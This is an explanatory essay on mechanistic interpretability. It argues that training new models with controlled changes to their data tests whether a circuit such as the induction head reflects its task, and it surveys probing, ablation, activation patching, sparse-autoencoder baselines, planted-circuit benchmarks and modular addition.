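# Controlled training experiments as a test of whether a learned circuit reflects its task

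## What it means for a circuit to reflect its task, and why retraining can test it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network's predictions on a large set of examples become less wrong. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, goes through trillions of these adjustments. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

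Mechanistic interpretability studies those mechanisms from the inside. Much of its work concerns circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the term formally. They treat everything the network computes as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define a circuit as a part of that graph that contributes to a particular behaviour.

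Researchers who find a circuit often also claim that it exists because the task requires it. Even an accurate wiring diagram of the finished network cannot settle this claim, because the diagram does not show why the circuit formed. The most direct test is to train new networks from scratch with one thing about the training changed, and see whether the circuit changes as the claim predicts.

### The induction head

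Induction heads are a kind of attention head. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls them arguably the most studied mechanism in large language models, which makes them a convenient example.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position to another. For every position it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *t* with the key at each position *t′* up to that point, and turns the matches into attention weights that add up to one:

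weight(*t* → *t′*) = softmax over *t′* of (*q*ₜ · *k*ₜ′ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the running list at position *t*.

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, a model that exploits repetition should predict C next. Two heads do this together. The previous-token head, in an early layer, writes into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of C carries a record of B. At the second B, the query of the induction head, in a later layer, matches that record, so the head puts most of its attention weight on C and its output raises the model's probability for C. These two steps happen in sequence, so they normally require two layers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025),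 in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite results that a model with fewer than two attention layers cannot perform the task unless its internal vectors become exponentially larger.

The usual measure of an induction head is its prefix-matching score. The experimenter feeds the model a string of random tokens, typically 50 of them, followed by the same string again. For each token in the second copy, the experimenter reads off how much attention the head gives to the token that followed its first occurrence, and averages:

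score = (1/*n*) × the sum, for *i* from *n*+1 to 2*n*, of the attention from position *i* to position *i* − (*n* − 1)

A score of 1 means all the attention goes to the correct position every time. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot reach this score by using memorized phrases.

### Four places a structure can come from

A high prefix-matching score describes a head in one network, but it doesn't show how the head arose. There are at least four possible explanations.

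The task is one possible reason the head exists. Text repeats itself. A surname that appears once in a story will probably appear again, often after the same first name, and a system that ignored this would predict the second occurrence less accurately than it could. If the head exists for that reason, it reflects the task.

But the training text may also contain repeats that have little to do with language. Web pages repeat the same boilerplate, and the tokenizer adds more repeats by splitting a rare name into the same fragments each time it occurs. Aoyama and colleagues note that this splitting inflates the number of repeated token pairs. A head that formed because of these fragments would reflect an incidental statistic of how the data was prepared, rather than something prediction itself requires.

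Other structures come from the network's design, from the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), or from chance. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats, and researchers assumed the classifier needed them. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says that performance improved when experimenters prevented such neurons from developing during training. The neurons were real and easy to interpret, but the task did not require them. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that explains them as a vestige of early training.

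Lastly, the analyst may be reading structure into the network. Interpretability tools can produce convincing results on networks that have learned nothing. Biderman and colleagues point out that two such tools yield plausible interpretations on networks with random weights. These are sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states down into candidate concepts, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output.

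Biderman and colleagues list sorting these candidates as an open problem, called "Differentiating Between Computation and Data Structure". They ask which structures in a network's internal states are surface patterns of the input, which show how the model processes it, and which are "best ascribed to minds of the people doing the research". More than one answer can be true of the same circuit. For example, an induction head might exist because of real repetition in text, be as strong as it is because of duplicated web pages, and be in its exact location by chance.

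### Training as a function with four inputs

It helps to write training down as a function:

*M* = *T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*)

*M* is the finished model. *D* is the training data, and *L* is the objective (the quantity that training minimises, such as the error in predicting the next token). *A* is the architecture together with the optimiser's settings, and *s* is the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. *D* and *L* together determine what counts as doing well at the task, so an experimenter has to change one of them to change what the task demands.

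Next, let *S*(*M*) be some measured property of the circuit, for instance the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the model. To find out what a feature of the data contributes, train models on *D* and on an altered version *D′*, and compare:

effect = average over *s* of *S*(*T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*)) − average over *s* of *S*(*T*(*D′*, *L*, *A*, *s*))

Suppose that ten runs on ordinary text reach an average best score of 0.80 and ten runs on text without repeats reach 0.05. The effect of the repeats on the score is 0.75 for this objective and architecture. Because the formula averages over seeds, the result describes the training setup, not any single model.

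The difference can be read as causal for the same reason as the result of a randomised drug trial. In a trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so no trait of the patients can affect both who is treated and who recovers, and the remaining differences between patients average out. Here the experimenter chooses the text for each condition and draws the seeds the same way in both. If the averages differ by more than seed-to-seed variation can explain, the change in the data caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

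An experimenter can train a network from the same seed under both conditions and subtract one result from the other, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. *LoRIF* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, uses a thorough version of this design. For each of 50 seeds, it trains one model on the full data and 50 more that each lack one example, for 2,550 runs in all. Runs with the same seed share their initial weights, data order and division into batches. Pairing works less well when *D′* is an entirely different text, because the same seed no longer produces the same sequence of examples, but comparing the averages for the two conditions is still valid.

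Comparing two existing models is a poor substitute for retraining. Public models that differ in their training text usually differ in size, architecture and optimiser settings too, and the text itself mixes many kinds of material. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models learn categories from text, trained models from scratch because this mixture could confound its results on open models.

Retraining can still leave a confound unless *D* and *D′* differ in the feature under test and in as little else as possible. Aoyama and colleagues first varied the context size, the length of text the model processes at once, and found that with shorter contexts, induction heads formed later and were weaker. A shorter context contains fewer repeats but also means fewer tokens per training step, so either could have been the cause. They then held context and batch size fixed and selected training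 text with more or fewer repeated pairs. The repeats affected how steeply the score rose once heads began to form (rank correlation 0.93) but had no significant effect on when formation began. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference in timing in the first experiment to the number of tokens per step.

With the contrast in hand, the four candidate sources make different predictions.

| If the circuit comes from | new training runs should show that |
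|---|---|
| the demands of the task | it weakens or vanishes when the regularity goes, and survives other changes to the data |
| incidental statistics of the data | it goes when the incidental feature goes, although the regularity that the task rests on is still there |
| the architecture, the optimiser or chance | it is much the same under *D* and *D′*, and varies with *A* or from seed to seed |
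| the analyst's reading | the same measurement finds it whatever the data, even in a network with random weights |

### Why editing the finished model answers something else

Interpretability researchers run many interventions. The most common is ablation, in which they remove or overwrite a component of a trained model and see what behaviour is lost. Ablation is a causal experiment, but it may not be enough to show whether a circuit reflects its task.

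Ablation cannot show why training produced a component, because that is a question about what would have happened under a different *D*, and ablation changes only *M*. It edits a given *M* into a damaged *M\** and compares how the two behave, while *D*, *L*, *A* and *s* stay fixed, so it shows what the component does now, in this model. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some moment in training). To learn more about the head's origins, experimenters have to interfere with its formation, for example by changing the architecture so that it can form more easily.

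*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The scheme separates three kinds of question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have altered the outcome in one particular case. Evidence that answers one kind of question is not enough to support a claim of the next kind. Ablating a circuit answers the second kind. According to the paper, it can show that the circuit has an effect on the prompts tested, for the type of ablation used, but not yet that the circuit is the only one responsible for the behaviour. Retraining on altered data also provides mostly the second kind of evidence, so it is not a higher form of evidence than ablation. It tests the effect of changing the training data rather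 than a component of the model.

A component's present job can also differ from the one it formed to do. Barez and colleagues report that some induction heads turn into another type of head later in training, and that heads of this type come to dominate a different skill, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Someone who ablated such a head at the end of training could describe its present job correctly and still be wrong about why it formed. Ablation can also mislead about the present job, as in Saphra's example in Quanta Magazine. Shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French simply because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network. The damage would then be little evidence about French and no evidence about how the neuron formed.

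### The claim that text repeats itself

In its simplest form, the claim is that induction heads exist because text repeats itself. Three predictions follow from it, and they should be written down before the training runs start.

To test whether repeats are necessary for induction heads to form, an experiment can remove the repeats from the training text. Models trained on the new text should not develop induction heads, whatever the seed. A few clear counterexamples are enough to show that the claim is false, or at least incomplete.

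If repeats are added to the training data, heads should become stronger, or appear in a setting where they had not. Sufficiency is a stronger condition, which requires heads to form whenever repeats are present, however the rest of the data varies. It can hold only relative to an architecture, since a one-layer network cannot learn an ordinary two-layer circuit no matter how much repetition the data contains.

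A control experiment leaves the repeats in the data alone and changes something else, such as which words are common. Heads should still form. Without this control, an experimenter cannot tell a response to repetition from a response to any disturbance of the data.

Aoyama and colleagues ran experiments of all three kinds, mostly on two-layer models with 50 million parameters, and found that the simple claim was only partly right. They split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared with some successor appears again (A B … A). Reliability is how often the same successor then follows (A B … A B). They trained 60 models on semi-natural text with different combinations of the two. Heads failed to form when either value was too low, so some repetition seems necessary. But reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads formed with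 a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although the two texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. So how well an earlier occurrence predicts what comes next matters more than how often text repeats itself. This is closer to a demand of the task than the original claim was, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found it by studying a finished model.

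Repetition alone was also not sufficient. In fully artificial data where each token was independent of the one before, no heads formed even at the highest repetition setting (0.9 for both quantities). When neighbouring tokens were somewhat dependent, high repetition always produced heads. In those cases, the overall distribution of token frequencies and the presence of word-like categories made no difference, as the control should show, but both mattered near the threshold.

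The 60-model grid has only one model per combination, so its results are not averaged over seeds as in the formula, and a single cell close to the threshold could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the pattern across the whole grid. The result also depends on the choice of *S*. The failure without local dependence holds for the prefix-matching score, but some of the same models showed partial induction-like behaviour on other measures.

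If induction heads do not form when repeats are removed from the training data, then repetition causes them in this setup. This does not show that every system that exploits repetition must contain an induction head, because another mechanism might work equally well. To show that the task requires induction heads, we would also need to find that different seeds and architectures arrive at the same solution.

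### Who argues for tests of this kind

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Saphra argued against relying only on static analysis, which examines a model's final state and ignores how it developed. Her title compares this approach to how naturalists studied animals before Darwin. For centuries, she recounts, Europeans believed that a cuckoo honoured a nesting bird by leaving an egg with it, and that the bird fed the chick out of hospitality. Without the evolutionary history, it was hard to see that the bird was being tricked. She thinks explanations of trained networks also risk becoming just-so stories, because a structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training.

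She accepts that static analysis can support simple claims, such as that a certain neuron is active when a certain property is present. Her own proposal is to repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, which takes few resources. But she also writes, "Causal claims require interventions!", and compares the situation to research on antibiotic resistance, where biologists deliberately expose bacteria to the drug. By that standard, observing a training run is not enough to support causal claims either. Trott gives an example in *How a model got its weights*. In a small language model, certain heads began to attend to disambiguating words (such as "marinated" before "lamb") at about the time the model began to tell the senses of a word apart. Trott favours the developmental approach but notes that the timing does not prove that the heads are responsible for this ability, and he and his co-author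 went on to ablate them. The ablations supported a role for the heads but could not reveal which feature of the training text gave rise to them.

Biderman and colleagues, Saphra among them, proposed a research programme based on this outlook in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, whereas most now ask why it gave a certain output for a certain input. Most mechanistic interpretability, they write, "neglects the ultimate cause of observed structures". One of the two approaches they recommend is to vary the training conditions across runs, and the other is to follow a single run step by step.

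None of these authors calls retraining the gold standard for claims about circuits, and the phrase seems to be rare in that literature. It is common in the neighbouring field of data attribution, which tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. *dattri* (2024), a software library for such methods, describes a class of benchmarks that treat retraining without certain data "as a gold standard". *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) reports that the field accepts variants of retraining as gold standards. It adds that when only the final model is available, the question has to change from what an example contributed to how sensitive the model is to that example.

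This standard is weak for single examples. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that removing one example usually changes a model so little that the noise between runs hides the effect. One remedy is to average over many retrainings, which gives a formula with the same form as the contrast above. Retraining is better suited to testing claims about circuits, because the experimenter removes a whole regularity and can expect a much larger effect.

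Linguists and cognitive scientists call this design controlled rearing. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) defines it as "manipulating data while holding the model constant", a method with a long history in cognitive science. According to *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), such studies alter or delete a specific set of constructions in the training text to establish which cues let a model generalise. They usually measure behaviour, whereas a circuit study would put a property of the model's internals in the place of *S*.

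In mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues come closest to endorsing controlled training experiments. Writing about the link between data statistics and what models can do, they judge that the strongest evidence "would come from controlled manipulation of the training data". Researchers seldom do this at realistic scale because it costs too much, so most claims about circuits still rest on the study of finished models.

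## What analysis of a finished model can and cannot show

Retraining produces a different model, so an investigator who wants to know why a deployed system gave a particular answer has to study that system. Analyzing a finished model also takes far less compute than training a new one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a typical evaluation as sampling a few thousand prompts and a few thousand interventions. Most such analysis relies on probing, ablation and activation patching, and the three methods support different conclusions.

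### Reading a property off the internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a standard case, in which a model has learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers freeze the model's weights, run new sentences through it, and save the vector it produces for each. They then train the probe to tell from the vector alone whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. If the probe does much better than the 50% it would get by guessing, the vectors contain information about tense.

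The probe should be simple. *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains that a complex probe may learn the task by itself, and then its accuracy reveals little about the model. As one safeguard, Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on a control version of the task from its accuracy on the real task. But even a simple probe with a good control shows only that the information is present. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that this information is not guaranteed to play a causal role in the model's behaviour.

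Ravichander and colleagues showed how wide this gap can be by retraining models. Their full training set had 392,702 sentence pairs. They trained four kinds of model on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense cannot help these models, because it never varies in their training data. For comparison, they trained the same four kinds of model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the procedure for whether the subject is singular or plural, and then for whether the object is.

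The probes did almost as well on models whose training task did not require the property. On tense, they reached 80 to 83% accuracy on models trained on ordinary pairs and 78 to 83% on those trained only on the past tense. The gap stayed below three points in all twelve comparisons, and in two of them the probe did slightly better on the model that did not need the property for its task.

This controlled training experiment, in which *S* was the accuracy of a probe, is evidence against the task being the source of the encoding. Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. That is still above chance, and in artificial data the models encoded even properties that the experimenters had added to the examples as random noise. Transformers have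 since replaced this type of model, so the percentages may not carry over, but it remains true that a probe can read a property that is not useful for the task.

### Removing and swapping components

Ablation and patching get closer to what the model uses, because the experimenter changes something inside it and watches the output.

To ablate an attention head, the experimenter measures the model's performance on a set of prompts, overwrites the head's output, and measures again. The replacement can be zeros, the head's average output, or its output on another prompt, and the choice can change the result. Zeros may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so some of the drop in performance may come from that unusual state rather than from losing the head. As a control, a careful experimenter also ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. If ablating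 the chosen head does clearly more damage, the head matters to this output, on these prompts, under this kind of replacement. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components may be doing the same job.

Activation patching is more precise. For example, a competent model completes the prompt "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to" with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the experimenter stores all the model's internal states. In the corrupted run, the prompt has Anna giving the ball, so the right answer is "Paul". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the experimenter replaces one component's output with the value stored from the clean run. If the model shifts back towards "Anna", that component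 carries information that helps decide the answer.

Let *g* be the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Paul". Asiaee writes the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores as

recovery = (*g*(patched) − *g*(corrupted)) / (*g*(clean) − *g*(corrupted))

and cuts it off at 0 and 1. If *g* is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. This direction tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it.

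By repeating this for every connection between components and keeping those with a large effect, researchers obtain a circuit. They can then check it by patching everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure how faithful a circuit is to its model as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is again a difference between two answers' scores, and "nothing" means the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They compute *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report the average distance from 1, so that lower is better. On the name-choice task in GPT-2 small, a much-studied early language model, patching each connection gave circuits with a distance of 0.02. Randomly chosen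 circuits scored 0.75.

That is strong evidence that patching can find the parts of a model that matter to a behaviour. Patching each connection separately becomes impractical in larger models, but approximations that use gradients (estimates of how a tiny change in one component would change the output) need only a few runs. One such approximation reached a distance of 0.00 on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

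### Interpretable features in random networks

Research on sparse autoencoders supports in detail the warning from Biderman and colleagues about tools that find structure in untrained networks. A language model's internal state at each token is a long vector whose individual entries rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce these vectors through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. Because so few are active, each unit tends to respond to something specific, such as a word or a topic, and researchers treat the units as candidate concepts.

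There are too many units to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model to interpret them. The model is given passages that activate a unit and writes a description of what they have in common. It is then given that description and passages with some tokens highlighted, and has to identify which highlights mark tokens where the unit was active. The more often it is right, the more interpretable researchers consider the unit.

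Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they also used random versions of the model. In one, they redrew every weight at random, keeping only the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Another was the same but kept the trained word vectors, and a third was the model before its first training step. They trained autoencoders on all of these models and scored 100 units from each autoencoder.

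In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector. This suggests that a random network preserves much of the regular structure in text because a given token always enters as the same vector. An autoencoder can then find that structure even though the network has learned nothing.

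The scores of trained and random models do not always overlap. In the smallest Pythia models the random versions scored lower, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers well. The units also differed. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Trained networks therefore contain something that random ones lack, but the standard score doesn't measure it. A high score cannot support the claim that training produced a feature, let alone that the task required it.

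### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even a sound analysis of a component that matters describes only one model, and another model may do the same task differently. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on the name-choice task with three models of about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

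All three score the correct name higher than the other on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu selected four kinds of heads by where they attend, and replaced the output of each group with its average. Two kinds are the previous-token and induction heads. The other two are name-mover heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the name that should come next, and subject-inhibition heads, which attend to the name that occurs twice and, in the usual account, lower its score.

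| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| subject-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The changes are in percentage points of accuracy. OLMoE starts lower because on about 41% of prompts it ranks some word that is not a name above both names. Removing previous-token heads almost destroys the ability in Pythia but slightly improves it in OLMo. In OLMoE, removing the name-movers lowers accuracy the most, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowers it by only half a point on average.

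The Pythia column also shows why a null result from ablation is weak evidence. The model does slightly better without its name-mover heads but loses 33 points without its subject-inhibition heads. It loses 53 points without both groups and begins to favour the wrong name. The first result alone would have made the name-movers look irrelevant.

If these results hold up, the task does not require a model to rely mainly on any particular one of the four kinds of head. But the contrast between models depends partly on the measure. Removing OLMoE's subject-inhibition heads does not change its accuracy, but it shrinks the correct name's lead over the other name from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, these heads matter in all three models. The study is also a preprint by a single author, and one of its reference points is in dispute. Xu reports that GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers first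 described this circuit, gets only 13% of the prompts right, while Mueller and colleagues report 92%. Their prompts and scoring differ, which may explain some of the gap.

Xu suggests that OLMoE relies on previous-token heads in the study's other three tasks because of its mixture-of-experts design. The comparison cannot establish this because Pythia differs from the other models in training text as well as design. There is also only one training run of each model, so the random seed could account for some of the variation.

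A single network can also have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the team could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network might do this by combining "A or B" with "A and B", or by combining "A without B" with "B without A".

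Méloux and colleagues first searched for sub-networks that reproduce the full network's output without error, and found many. For a given sub-network, they found several consistent accounts of which logical operation each unit performs. They also started from an algorithm and looked for units whose states behave like its intermediate steps when the experimenter swaps those states between inputs. They tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each fitted perfectly in several places.

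They discuss whether this matters, and one answer is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes. It helps less with the claim that a task requires a certain circuit, because that claim has to be about one circuit rather than several incompatible ones. Retraining adds evidence, since two algorithms that fit one network equally well may predict different responses to a change in the training data. It does not remove the ambiguity, because the experimenter still has to measure *S* in every new model with the same tools.

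### Stricter tests and better baselines

Some researchers have responded to these findings by holding circuits to a stricter standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three informal ideas about circuits into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do as well as the whole model, so on a random prompt each should beat the other about half the time: |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε, with ε set to 0.1.
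- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should carry no information about how the full model performs.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. Removing one should change the score more than removing a connection that is known to be irrelevant, which Shi and colleagues obtain by adding random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two had been hand-coded into a transformer, and both passed every test. None of the four that researchers had found in trained models passed the test of equivalence to its model. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The circuits for name choice and for comparing years ("the war lasted from 1732 to 17…") failed all three.

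These tests are demanding. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, a much easier standard, and found them far from random. The published circuits therefore contain real information about their models, but they are approximations. In two cases, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference. The null hypothesis in the demanding tests is that a circuit meets the ideal, so a pass means only that the evidence against that hypothesis was too weak to reject it.

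Random baselines address a more basic worry, that a method would have produced an impressive number whatever it was applied to. Heap and colleagues recommend them as routine for sparse autoencoders, and Xu's random heads serve the same purpose. Asiaee adds the missing error bars. His simplest formula, *n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), requires 738 tests to estimate average recovery to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The formula holds only if the experimenter fixes the number of tests in advance. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they like them, so he also provides wider intervals that remain valid under that practice. On name-choice circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

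Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a different reply, that circuits that look different can still be the same mechanism. Their task was plain copying, in which the model should produce D after A B C D … A B C. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare tokens to common ones, and added a fifth condition that mixed tokens according to their frequency. In each condition, they ran an automatic circuit search three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

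The circuits looked more specialised from their connections than they did when tested. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, but connections that the search had found for only one frequency band also helped on the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between prompts with rare and common tokens did not reduce performance. Repeated searches under identical conditions also returned different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search procedure.

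Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these checks would miss a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule, and ran the same analysis, which detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation within components or at particular token positions, so some could exist there.

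This makes non-uniqueness less of a problem, since many of the circuits that fit a model may be interchangeable descriptions of one process. It does not resolve the XOR case, in which the competing explanations were different algorithms. It also does not explain away the contrast between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in what happens when the heads are removed, not merely in which connections a search returns.

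### Networks with circuits that researchers put there

These evaluations cannot directly test whether a method has found the true circuit of a naturally trained model, because nobody knows what that circuit is. Researchers have therefore built networks whose circuits they know.

The tool Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network follows the program exactly, but most of its weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. Geiger and colleagues developed an alternative, interchange intervention training, which uses ordinary training to push a network towards a chosen algorithm.

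Their smallest example is logical AND. The algorithm stores the first input as *V*₁ and the second as *V*₂, and outputs true if both are true. The network has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

The network answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is above zero, and it is right on all four possible inputs. One way to test whether *h*₁ plays the part of *V*₁ is to run the network on a base input of (0, 1), but give *h*₁ the value it takes on a source input of (1, 0). In the algorithm, the same swap sets *V*₁ to true while *V*₂ is already true, so the output should be true. In the network, *h*₁ is 0.45 and *h*₂ is 0.5, so the total is −0.05 and the network answers "false". Over all 32 combinations of base, source and unit, the network agrees with the algorithm in 26, or 81.25%. Its internal states therefore do not work as the algorithm specifies, even though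 it answers all four inputs correctly.

Interchange intervention training uses such disagreements as errors to correct:

loss = sum over base *b* and source *s* of Loss(algorithm's output after the swap, network's output after the same swap)

A single training step on the example raises agreement to 100% and leaves the ordinary answers unchanged. A loss of zero guarantees that the algorithm is an accurate causal summary of the network.

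That guarantee covers only the components that the experimenter matched to a step of the algorithm. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that the remaining components can still influence the answer, because the training does not constrain them. They added a second penalty that applies whenever swapping the state of an unmatched component changes the output. With this stricter version they trained 86 small transformers, 85 on compiled programs and one on a simplified name-choice circuit. Training each one usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

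Because the correct circuit is known, a method can be scored on how well it separates connections inside the circuit from those outside it. On the 16 main models, ACDC, which tests connections one by one with patching, scored clearly higher than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. The planted networks have very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they made no errors. These small gradients could have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each planted network also contains only one circuit, whereas a language model contains a great many.

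Mueller and colleagues combine both approaches. Most of their benchmark uses ordinary models and shared tasks, where they can score a circuit only by how faithfully it reproduces behaviour. For name choice they also trained a model with a planted circuit, and found that a method can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. Patching every connection was the best method on GPT-2 small, but on the planted circuit it scored 0.28 out of a possible 1, below the 0.44 average for random guessing. They suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat faithfulness as proof that a method has found the right circuit.

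A second part of the benchmark compares ways of locating a single step of an algorithm, such as carrying a digit in addition, inside a model's vectors. Directions trained for this purpose did best overall, and units from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw entries of the vector.

If a method reliably recovers planted circuits, researchers have some reason to trust it on a natural model. But a planted circuit exists because the experimenters added a term to the training objective that rewards it, so recovering it is no evidence that ordinary training on the same task would produce a similar one. In principle, they could use the same sentences to train one network to choose names with previous-token heads and another to choose them with name-mover heads. A good method would find the planted circuit in each network, but neither result would show which circuit, if either, ordinary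 training would produce.

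## Small models trained on tasks whose structure is known

Researchers know the right answer for a planted circuit because they put it there. In a related design, they train the network normally and work out the right answer from the task. They pick a task simple enough that they can write down its solutions, train a small network on that task alone, and compare the network's circuit with those solutions. The training objective doesn't reward any particular mechanism, so if the network arrives at one of the written solutions, ordinary training produced it.

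The advantage of this design is that the experimenter knows the training data completely (*D* in *M* = *T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*)). In a small arithmetic task, the experimenter can list every input, so boilerplate and tokenizer quirks cannot explain the circuits that form. However, these networks are very different from language models.

### Addition on a clock face

The most studied task of this kind is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In general, the task is to find the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1.

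Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute *a* + *b* modulo 113. The model has four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 neurons. Its input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the rest formed the test set. The network soon answered every training pair correctly while still failing on the test pairs, as a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. A network that has grokked must have found some rule that covers pairs it never saw, but its accuracy doesn't show which rule.

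Nanda and colleagues began with the embeddings, the 128-entry vectors that the model learns, one for each number. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to see how the entries change as the number goes from 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and later parts of the model used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles between 0 and 113.

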